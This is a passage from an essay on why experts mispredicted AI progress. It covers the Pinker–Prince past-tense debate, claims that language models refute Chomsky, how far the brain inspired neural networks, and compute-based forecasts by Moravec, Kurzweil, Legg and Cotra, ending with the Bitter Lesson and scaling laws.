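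In a long 1988 critique, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the network's childlike stage came from the training schedule, which began with a few mostly irregular verbs and then suddenly added hundreds of mostly regular ones. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) recounts their estimate that the network preferred the correct past tense for only about 67% of English verbs. It made errors that children rarely make, such as "ated" for "ate", and gave irregular forms to regular verbs, such as "pang" for "pinged". Pinker and Prince proposed instead that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones, and sometimes extend an irregular pattern to a verb that sounds similar.

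Kirov and Cotterell tried again with a modern network that read a verb one sound at a time and produced its past tense the same way. They found that most of the 1988 criticisms no longer applied and that the network did better than a non-neural model of the kind Pinker and Prince favoured. Pinker and Prince had been right about the 1986 network, but anyone who took their critique as a forecast about all networks was wrong.

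Psychologists can compare networks with people by asking both for the past tense of invented verbs. For "spling", some people say "splinged", while others say "splang" or "splung". *Are we there yet?* (2019) ran Kirov and Cotterell's network many times on such verbs and found that its match with human answers varied from run to run. The combined runs still matched human answers less well than an older rule-based model did. The network could produce correct past tenses, but it wasn't a good model of how people choose them.

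### Do language models refute Chomsky?

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argues that modern networks have settled much of this dispute. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) describes language models as genuine theories of language, and says that they have bypassed Chomsky's framework and undermined strong claims that language is innate. In his view, a model's connection strengths are a detailed account of grammar and meaning that, unlike most linguists' theories, produces fluent language. He went further in the earlier preprint, saying that the models' success undermined "virtually every strong claim" of innateness that Chomsky's school had made.

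Many linguists reply that a model can perform well without explaining how people use language. In Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), the computational linguist Tal Linzen says that models may do what people do "for very different reasons". Philip Resnik, one of the researchers who replied to Futrell and Mahowald, compares models and people to sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a dolphin scientist would still learn a lot from studying a shark, because the comparison would show which assumptions about hunting were too narrow.

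They think that language models don't replace linguistic theory, which still gives the best description of what speakers know. But they think the models weaken the idea that learning a language requires strict constraints specific to language. The models' own biases are looser and may be useful for many other tasks. This seems more defensible than Piantadosi's conclusion, since showing that one kind of learner doesn't need innate grammar doesn't show that children learn without it.

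Connectionists forecast the abilities of neural networks better than Chomsky's school did. Futrell and Mahowald remark that a connectionist from the 1980s could look at today's models and claim to have known that they would work, while a follower of Chomsky would find this harder. The connectionists had a theory of their own, so this doesn't show that theories in general mislead people. Not all linguists shared Chomsky's view. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, Aaronson quotes the linguistics professor Christopher Manning, who thought it sad that Chomsky, a great innovator, was now "conservatively trying to block exciting new approaches".

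The best evidence for Chomsky's side is the amount of data that models need. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) point out in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data. Kallini and colleagues used a collection of about 100 million words, designed to resemble an English-speaking child's experience. The Qwen2.5 models learned from 18 trillion tokens, according to Jia and colleagues, which is 180,000 times that number. The gap is larger for young children, who hear around 10 million words in their first two to five years, according to Yang and colleagues.

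Children must therefore have some advantage in learning language that these models lack, but it need not be innate grammar. Children also see what people are talking about, hear tone of voice and get answers when they speak, while most language models learn mainly from text. One way to test whether innate grammar matters is to give networks a bias towards human-like grammar before training and see whether they then learn from less data. Bowers and Mitchell say that a recent attempt by McCoy and Griffiths didn't reduce the need for data by much, and they believe that the models still lack the right innate biases. But one would expect the same result if innate grammar isn't what makes children learn so quickly.

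## Did the methods that worked follow biology?

The symbolists and Chomsky's school held different theories, but both expected too little of neural networks, and neither based its theory on nerve cells. This suggests that experts go wrong when they follow elegant theories that depart from how the brain works. The best-known advocate of this explanation is Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers who made backpropagation famous in 1986. He isn't neutral, since he spent his career on neural networks, the approach that won.

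### Hinton's argument

Hinton told Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that AI began with two approaches. Almost everyone chose logic, because they thought reasoning was what made people special. A minority, which he said included John von Neumann and Alan Turing, wanted to study perception, intuition and movement first and leave reasoning for later. They hoped to find out how brains learn these skills by changing the strengths of connections between neurons. Hinton thinks the majority was wrong to start with reasoning. Because people are, in his words, "just a jumped-up ape", he thinks an account of intelligence should begin with what other animals can do.

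In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) draw the same contrast between logic-inspired and brain-inspired approaches. They suggest that people reason mainly by intuitive analogy, and that step-by-step logic developed much later.

The brain also gave Hinton's side a reason for confidence when they had little support from experiments. Hinton says symbolic researchers were sure that a network starting with random connections and improving in tiny steps would get stuck, like a climber who only walks uphill and ends up on the nearest foothill instead of on Everest. Large networks turned out to reach very good solutions, if not the best ones. The brain was some evidence that they would, because it is a large network that learns. The evidence wasn't conclusive, since a brain might start with a lot of useful structure already in place, as Chomsky believed.

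Hinton's history also counts against his explanation. In 1986 he and his colleagues thought they had more or less solved vision and language. Their kind of network went on to read the amounts on about 10% of North American cheques, but it couldn't recognise ordinary objects in photographs. He now says they mainly lacked data and computing power. At the time it was embarrassing to claim that a thousand times as much of each might help, and the networks needed about a million times as much. The brain-inspired researchers had therefore chosen the right approach but expected it to succeed about 25 years too early. For most of that time it disappointed people just as the logical approach did.

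### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

The best evidence for Hinton comes from vision. Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle and place. Complex cells responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere in a small area, and Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each one combined the signals of several simple cells. In 1980 the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima used this arrangement in a network called the neocognitron, which alternated layers that detected features with layers that tolerated small shifts in position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. Networks of this type are called convolutional networks.

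Hinton explained the principle to Mounk with a network that recognises birds. In the first layer, a unit looks at two neighbouring columns of three pixels, with positive connections to the left column and negative connections to the right one. It responds when the left column is brighter, so it detects a small vertical edge. If both columns are equally bright, the inputs cancel. Units in the next layer combine edges into shapes that might be a beak or an eye, and units above those respond to a beak and an eye in the right positions for a head. Research on the brain inspired these kinds of feature, but training finds the connection strengths, so nobody has to program the beak detector.

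AlexNet, a convolutional network, almost halved the previous error rate in the 2012 contest. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe it as basically the kind of network LeCun's group had been developing for years, and attribute its win mainly to its training images and graphics chips.

Even here, the engineers copied only some of the biology. A convolutional network uses the same connection strengths to detect an edge at every position in an image, so what it learns in one corner applies everywhere. Cells in different parts of the cortex have no known way of keeping their connections identical. AlexNet also used rectified units, which output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Neuroscientists had long proposed that real cells do something similar, but Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call it a surprise that these units made deep networks easy to train.

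### Reward and dopamine

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers, has a different link to biology. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed methods that learn from the gap between expected and actual reward. They drew on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. Leaving out a factor that discounts distant rewards, the gap is

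δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received and V is the future reward the system expects from a situation. Suppose a drink of juice is worth 1. An animal that gets one without warning has a δ of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once a light reliably comes on before the juice, the light produces 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice itself produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice then fails to arrive, δ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

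The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz found much the same pattern in monkeys. At first, their dopamine cells fired when they got unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead, and paused if the juice didn't come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared these responses with the algorithm in a 1997 paper. The match is striking, but the biology that helped create the algorithm was the behaviour of whole animals. Knowledge of dopamine can't have guided it, because the algorithm came first.

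Later work has tried to explain how the brain identifies which connections contributed to a success when dopamine reaches so many at once. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes a simulated circuit for learning a song. When two inputs reach a cell in the right order, the active connection acquires a temporary chemical trace. If the song then improves, dopamine arrives while the trace is still present. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports that mice became experts through different strategies, that their dopamine signals reflected those strategies, and that a deep network trained with similar signals reproduced the variety.

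### Backpropagation in the brain

Backpropagation is harder to reconcile with biology, although nearly every large network depends on it. Francis Crick, who turned to neuroscience after helping discover the structure of DNA, called most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects" in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989). Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021) quotes his judgment that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation.

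The main difficulty is that backpropagation uses the strength of the forward connection to calculate the error it sends back, but a nerve cell has no obvious way of finding out the strength of connections on another cell. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. For example, an output unit gives 0.5 when it should give 1, and a unit in the layer below connects to it with a strength of 0.8. Backpropagation multiplies the error of 0.5 by 0.8 and sends back 0.4, which means the lower unit should have been more active. If the strength were −0.8, it would send back −0.4, which means the lower unit should have been less active.

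In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) got round this problem by multiplying the error by fixed random numbers instead of the true connection strengths. The network still learned. Suppose the random number is 0.3. Whenever the output is too low, the lower unit receives a positive message and becomes more active. Ordinary learning strengthens connections from active units to an output that is too low, so the forward connection also drifts towards a positive value. It has adapted to a message that was meaningless at first. According to Quanta Magazine, the method works on simple problems but performs worse than backpropagation in deeper networks.

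Other researchers have proposed networks that settle into a stable state, are nudged towards the right answer, settle again, and learn from the difference between the two states. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and learns from the prediction errors. This can approximate backpropagation very closely, but it takes many rounds of adjustment for each input, which might be too slow for an animal that has to react quickly. Pieter Roelfsema's group combined a dopamine-like signal with attention, which marks the cells responsible for an action, and reported learning only two to three times slower than backpropagation.

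Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, say that the models they review learn as efficiently as artificial networks, but Hinton told Mounk that nobody had been highly successful. He has reason to be careful. At a meeting in 2007 he joked that his daughter replied "Oh, Daddy, not again" when he announced at dinner that he had finally worked out how the brain works.

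The best experimental evidence comes from a February 2026 study in *Nature*, described by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Mark Harnett's team connected eight to ten cells in a mouse's brain to a display and gave the mouse a sugary reward when some of these cells became more active and others less. Mice learned to do this within a week. The two groups of cells received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches that collect a cell's inputs, and when the team suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn. The cortex seems to send individual cells their own corrections, as backpropagation does, in addition to broadcasting one signal to all of them. The experiment doesn't show how the brain works out each correction.

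*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) describes one way the brain might approximate backpropagation. In the simulation, some cells carry information and others carry errors, and the connections between areas are based on the visual cortex of macaques. The circuit doesn't need separate forward and backward phases. It keeps working across many areas, while two rival models failed with more than two. It is still a model, but experiments can test its predictions.

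Crick may yet turn out to have been wrong about the brain. Even if he was right, engineers in 1989 were better off ignoring his objection, because insisting on a learning rule that nerve cells could plausibly carry out would have meant giving up the most successful training method in the field. Crick himself didn't advise engineers to do that. In an undated interview, he said that ideas from brain-like parallel computing would probably become more and more useful.

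### The transformer

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from engineers at Google who wanted better machine translation. Earlier translation networks were mostly recurrent: they read one word at a time and carried a running memory forward. That is closer to how a person listens, and the brain is full of recurrent connections. But recurrent networks are slow to train, because each step depends on the one before. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues removed the recurrence so that the network could process all the words of a training sentence at once.

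Instead of keeping a running memory, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how well a word's query matches each key and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a pronoun's query gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three earlier words, the network passes on a mixture of 70% of the first word's value, 20% of the second's and 10% of the third's. The engineers called this attention, a word from psychology, but they justified the design by its translation quality and training speed.

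### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, used an evolutionary argument much like Hinton's to reach a different conclusion. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move around, and comparatively little time to add language and reasoning. He inferred that seeing and moving were the hard part. He also argued that a robot needs no internal model of its surroundings, because it can look again.

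Brooks's robots had layers of behaviour that connected sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. Each layer worked on its own, so the robot could still avoid a chair if the exploring layer failed. The approach was good for simple machines that had to work in real rooms, and iRobot, which he co-founded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002.

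Artificial life and the simulation of adaptive behaviour, the two fields Brooks worked in during the 1980s and 1990s, didn't lead to general intelligence. Brooks (2017) wrote that they had made some progress towards complete creatures and then stalled.

Deep learning succeeded by using layers of internal representations, which Brooks had advised against. Language models also don't fit well with Hinton's version of the argument, in which perception and movement come first and reasoning follows. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while robots still had trouble with ordinary housework. Models trained mostly on text picked up a good deal of reasoning without first learning to perceive and move as a cat does.

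### Projects that stayed close to the brain

The Blue Brain Project stayed close to biology and still fell far short of its founder's forecast, which suggests that drifting from biology was not the main cause of failure. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate brain tissue cell by cell. In a 2009 talk, he said that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 the project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, while a human brain has around 86 billion. Later models were larger but still covered only parts of rodent brains.

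The European Union backed Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project, in 2013. It was to run for ten years and cost about €1 billion, and its most famous aim was to simulate the human brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in an open letter in 2014, many because they thought a full simulation was premature. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and its managers turned towards shared tools and data. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced detailed brain atlases, a computing platform for neuroscientists and models that help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, but it had not simulated a human brain. Markram's date was wrong, but it would be unfair to judge either of his projects only as an attempt at AI, because both also aimed to advance neuroscience and medicine.

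More money might not have solved the problem. Brooks noted in 2017 that scientists had known the wiring of a small worm, with 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections, for about thirty years, yet a project to simulate the worm from the bottom up was not halfway there. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly or how the connections change. Researchers have since done better with the fruit fly. In 2024 a model based on the wiring of more than 125,000 of the fly's nerve cells correctly predicted several that take part in feeding. The model's cells were much simpler than Blue Brain's.

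Jeff Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, wanted to copy the cortex's principles without simulating every cell. In *On Intelligence* (2004) he argued that the whole cortex runs one basic procedure, which stores sequences and predicts what comes next, and that researchers would have to understand it before they could build intelligent machines. He founded the company Numenta in 2005 to put the theory into software. The software was useful for detecting unusual readings in data streams but never rivalled deep learning at recognising images or handling language. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) Hawkins added that each of the cortex's many small columns learns its own models of objects, and that the columns vote on what the animal is perceiving.

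Hawkins was partly right. Language models learn by predicting what comes next, which is close to what he said intelligence requires. But he was wrong that understanding the cortex had to come first, because engineers built these models without that understanding.

### Do language models resemble the brain anyway?

A defender of the biological view could reply that engineers arrived at the brain's methods unintentionally. To test this, researchers record brain activity while people read or listen, and feed the same words to a language model. They then fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal activity, and check it on recordings they had held back. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and his colleagues compared 43 models this way. On some recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the activity that could be predicted given the noise in the measurements. Models that were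 better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better.

These scores may be inflated. Researchers commonly decide at random which moments of a recording to use for fitting and which to hold back, so most held-back moments fall right next to ones used for fitting. Brain activity changes slowly, so those neighbouring moments look alike. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and his colleagues reanalysed three widely used sets of recordings and found that, with this kind of split, a formula based only on the time between moments did better than the language models.

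Even a sound match wouldn't show why the model and the brain are alike. Both have to track which words are related when they process the same sentences, and a formula could detect that shared information even if they use different methods. Researchers also found the match after the engineering was done, as they did with dopamine, so it can't show that engineers succeeded by following biology.

### How much biology was enough?

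The artificial neuron was always a drastic simplification of the biological one. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) argue that large-scale learning became practical because the artificial neuron left out features such as the cell's changing voltage, the timing of its spikes and the separate processing in its dendrites. Some researchers have since put the spikes back, but the versions that scale up are still trained with an approximation to backpropagation.

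The hardware lottery may partly explain this too, since today's chips are good at multiplying large blocks of numbers but inefficient at reproducing the scattered, irregular activity of a brain. But Al Mubasher and Awad point out that brain-like chips don't by themselves provide a way to train a large network.

Brains also face a different problem from language models. By Hinton's figures, a person has about 100 trillion connections and lives for about two billion seconds, or 50,000 connections for every second of experience. The largest language models have about a trillion connections and trillions of training examples. The brain has to learn a lot from little experience, while a language model has to fit a huge amount of experience into relatively few connections, so the best learning rule for one may be a poor choice for the other. Digital computers have another advantage over brains,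 which can't pass their connections to each other. *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), CSER's announcement of a lecture by Hinton, explains that digital computers can run exactly the same computation on different pieces of hardware, though this takes a lot of energy.

The claim that theories failed because they drifted from biology is therefore too strong. The brain's example helped at a coarse level by encouraging a few researchers to keep working on large, layered networks that learn by adjusting their connections when most of the field had given up. Copying the brain in more detail did little more for AI, and the two most important later steps, backpropagation and the transformer, moved away from what anyone knew about nerve cells. It would have been hard to see in advance which details mattered. Crick said in his interview that people would be able to look back and call some approaches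 a waste of time, but that until then, "We can only just have our prejudices."

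## Did people who extrapolated computing power do better than the theorists?

Some forecasters took only one thing from biology, an estimate of how much computation a brain does. They extended the historical fall in the price of computing to predict when machines could do as much, and assumed that intelligence would follow. Simple extrapolation had already done better than experts at forecasting politics and most of the energy technologies, but those forecasts concerned quantities that people were measuring, and nobody could measure how close a computer was to thinking.

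### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec began making these estimates as a student in the early 1970s, when even simple computer vision overwhelmed his laboratory's mainframe. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he estimated a brain does about a trillion operations a second, a million times more than AI researchers' computers did, and that colleagues found this horribly pessimistic.

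Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the best-known version of the argument. It starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. A retina reports edges and movement in about a million patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each report, so matching the retina takes

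1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). A brain is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS, which is 100 trillion instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In the 1980s Moravec had multiplied by the number of neurons instead, and got an estimate a tenth as large. He checked the new figure against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. That was a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody knows the real share.

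Moravec expected supercomputers to pass 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions a second) within a decade and home computers to do so before 2030. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second in 2005. In 2022, Nvidia's $1,599 RTX 4090 graphics card did about 80 trillion, and more at the lower precision that neural networks can use. Instructions and arithmetic operations aren't quite the same, but his hardware forecast was about right.

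Blue Gene/L simulated nuclear weapons, and nobody in 2005 knew how to make it think. The 2022 card could run programs that drew pictures or held a conversation, but companies had trained the best of these on far larger machines. Moravec partly foresaw this. He expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from many examples and manufacturers to copy the results into millions of smaller machines, which is close to how companies now produce language models.

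Hans Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would acquire human skills. He compared computing power to a flood that had already covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and would cover movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within fifty years. Machines did master contest mathematics before housework, but they learned to converse fluently before either, though he had placed conversation among the last skills they would acquire.

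Moravec attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. He argued that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because researchers moved from expensive shared machines to cheap ones of their own. He was right that those machines were too weak, which McCarthy had disputed. But McCarthy had a point that AI needed breakthroughs, since researchers in 1970 also lacked a way to train networks with several layers.

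Moravec's record looks less consistent when his earlier forecasts are included. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the necessary computer in about ten years. By the end of the decade his estimate was twenty years, with spending like that of the weapons laboratories. Nobody spent the money, so these forecasts can't simply be counted as wrong. But his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, and his forecast date would have moved much further if computers hadn't been improving so quickly.

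### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technology as a whole improves exponentially. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and described life in 2009 and 2019. He later claimed to have been right on 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers judge 172 predictions for 2009 from the book. In the first group's assessments, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group was harsher, at 30% and 57%.

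Armstrong still thought this was much better than chance for such specific predictions, but he had no baseline to compare it with. The percentages also depend on how a scorer divides the text into predictions. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, but that most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one assessor marked the first false and the second true. If one failed prediction made three others impossible, Armstrong would count four mistakes, but Kurzweil could reasonably count one.

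Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, Armstrong's assessors judged 24% at least weakly true and 67% at least weakly false. The five predictions that every assessor marked false were all about virtual reality and other simulated experience.

Kurzweil was also wrong about hardware, where extrapolation should have helped him most. He expected a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 to do 20 million billion calculations a second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that did 11 trillion, about 1,800 times fewer. Several graphics cards working at low precision would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. One reader of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had done better on software, since live captions and usable translation apps had arrived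 just in time. Kurzweil also expected most computing to go to neural networks and to genetic algorithms, a method that improves programs by mutation and selection. Neural networks did come to play a large role, but genetic algorithms remained a minor method.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote on his blog in 2009 that his forecast for human-level AI had a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. At the end of 2011 he kept this forecast and added that he expected a single system to learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language within eight years. No such system existed by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which used one network to caption images, chat and control a robot arm, came in 2022. In a 2023 interview, Legg still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and traced his view to reading Kurzweil around 2001. His forecast and Kurzweil's therefore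 aren't independent, and if both come true they should count as little more than one success. Neither date has arrived yet. The forecasts look good mainly because expert opinion has moved towards them, partly under DeepMind's influence.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train a mind, whereas Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run one. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

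She measured computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. She used six reference points, or anchors, for how many FLOP training might need. Epoch AI explains that the lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does between birth and age 32. At her central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, most of it in nematode worms. The genome anchor assumes a system that computes like a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

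The other three anchors got most of the weight. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated them with the formula

training computation = F × H × KP^α

where F is the computation the network does per second and P is its number of parameters. She set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴. KP^α is the number of lessons the network needs, which grows with its size, and she took α to be about 0.8 from early measurements of language models. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of activity it takes to find out whether a change made the network better or worse. A network that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. Raising H from a minute to a week multiplies the requirement by 10,000. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and her central estimates ran from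 about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones.

CeSIA gives her weights as 15% for short horizons, 30% for medium and 20% for long. The other three anchors shared 25%, and she kept 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. Each anchor was a range, so the weighted mixture was a probability distribution over the computation required. She then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much the largest project would spend. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of the distribution that the largest project could afford by then. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

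Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. She had lowered the bar for calling AI transformative, thought short-horizon training more promising, and found progress surprisingly fast. In a later post grading her forecasts for 2025, she found that she had overestimated scores on most benchmarks and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. She also gave a 10% chance that AI could do nearly all AI research by the end of 2026.

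### "The trick that never works"

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called such estimates "the trick that never works" in the title of a 2021 essay. One of his examples was Moravec, who in 1988 had expected human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, he thought, somebody would find better ones first. In 1900, for example, a larger budget for known methods would not have produced a working aeroplane, but aeroplanes were common by 1920.

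Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) finds that no such new approach has appeared and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. It attributes the late date to one estimate. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates put the figure at about 200%. Combined with growth in computing power, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of about 3.6-fold. Ten years at the faster rate produce as much growth as eighteen and a half at the slower one.

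Her main source was a study that found the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't work on it directly, and she admitted she had done very little research on the question. Even the study's rate would have been much too low a forecast.

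However, the review measures Cotra's error against what forecasters believe now. The economy isn't doubling every two and a half years, so we can't yet say whether a median of 2052 is right. Blaming the error on one bad number is also too simple. A reader of the review objected that Cotra's 2022 update changed about five assumptions, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the largest runs passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁴ by 2022 without transforming the economy, so that anchor was too low if taken literally. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, and adjusting for five years of threefold annual improvement raises the Grok 4 figure to about 1.2 × 10²⁹. The short-horizon estimate is roughly 80 times larger than that, and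 the long-horizon estimate is 800 million times larger. If effective computation kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon estimate in 2027 and the long-horizon estimate in 2034, though growth could easily slow before then.

The review also says that short horizons are ruled out, because AI can already do tasks lasting much longer than seconds and still isn't generally intelligent. But H concerns feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a model can do. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do some work that takes people hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Companies now also train models on longer tasks, but these results are still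 evidence that short-horizon training can achieve more than Cotra first assumed.

Models like hers depend heavily on their inputs. Epoch built a similar one in 2023 that used scaling laws instead of biology, and Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran it with three sets of inputs. Epoch's own inputs, which continued past trends, gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. Inputs from experts in the 2022 tournament, not all of whom worked on AI, gave 2052, and those from superforecasters gave 2065. The largest cause of the difference was spending on training, which Epoch expected to grow by 34–91% a year and superforecasters by 6–11%. The experts' inputs implied a 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they said 16%.

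### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

People who extrapolated hardware trends forecast dates. In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, used the same trend to forecast which methods would succeed. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that for seventy years AI researchers had built their own knowledge of a subject into programs, which helped at first and was "personally satisfying to the researcher". He said that search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, overtook these programs every time, and gave chess, Go, speech recognition and vision as examples. The essay comes close to a general explanation of pet theories, which is that researchers prefer methods that make their own understanding seem important.

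Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, so the method still relied on human insight. He added that networks needed far more examples than a child does, that training them used a lot of energy, and that chips were no longer improving at the old rate. Sutton's examples were also all successes, so they don't show how often relying on computing power fails.

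Measurements soon made the argument more precise. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how a language model's error falls as computing power grows. OpenAI later used a curve of this kind to forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and the forecast was accurate, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Few forecasts in the history of AI have been so exact, but this one concerned how well the model would predict text, which doesn't directly determine what it can do.

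The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the larger claim in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020), soon after the release of GPT-3. He argued that once researchers have a design that keeps improving with size, training ever larger versions of it will produce increasingly intelligent behaviour. In his account, a model that predicts text first learns common letters and words, then grammar. When these are no longer enough to reduce its error, it has to learn facts and reasoning. For instance, a model can better predict the last page of a detective story if it can work out who did it. Few researchers held this view in 2020, and the next several years went largely as Gwern expected.

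The details needed correcting, however. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the earlier scaling laws had led companies to build models that were too large for their training data. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. By 2025 enlarging pretraining alone seemed to bring smaller gains. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) took GPT-5 as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from it compared with reinforcement learning. Models had also begun to improve by using more computation for each answer. This fits Sutton's emphasis on search and learning better than it fits the strongest form of Gwern's hypothesis, although Sutton himself later doubted that language models were the right route.

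Brooks was wrong if he thought slower progress in chips would soon stop the trend, because companies spent more and bought more specialised hardware. He was right that human ingenuity would continue to matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's review, computing power for training doubles about 1.8 times a year, and better algorithms add the equivalent of another 1.6 doublings. By those figures, nearly half of the combined growth has come from ideas, though researchers needed large computers to test many of them.

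### How much credit do the extrapolators deserve?

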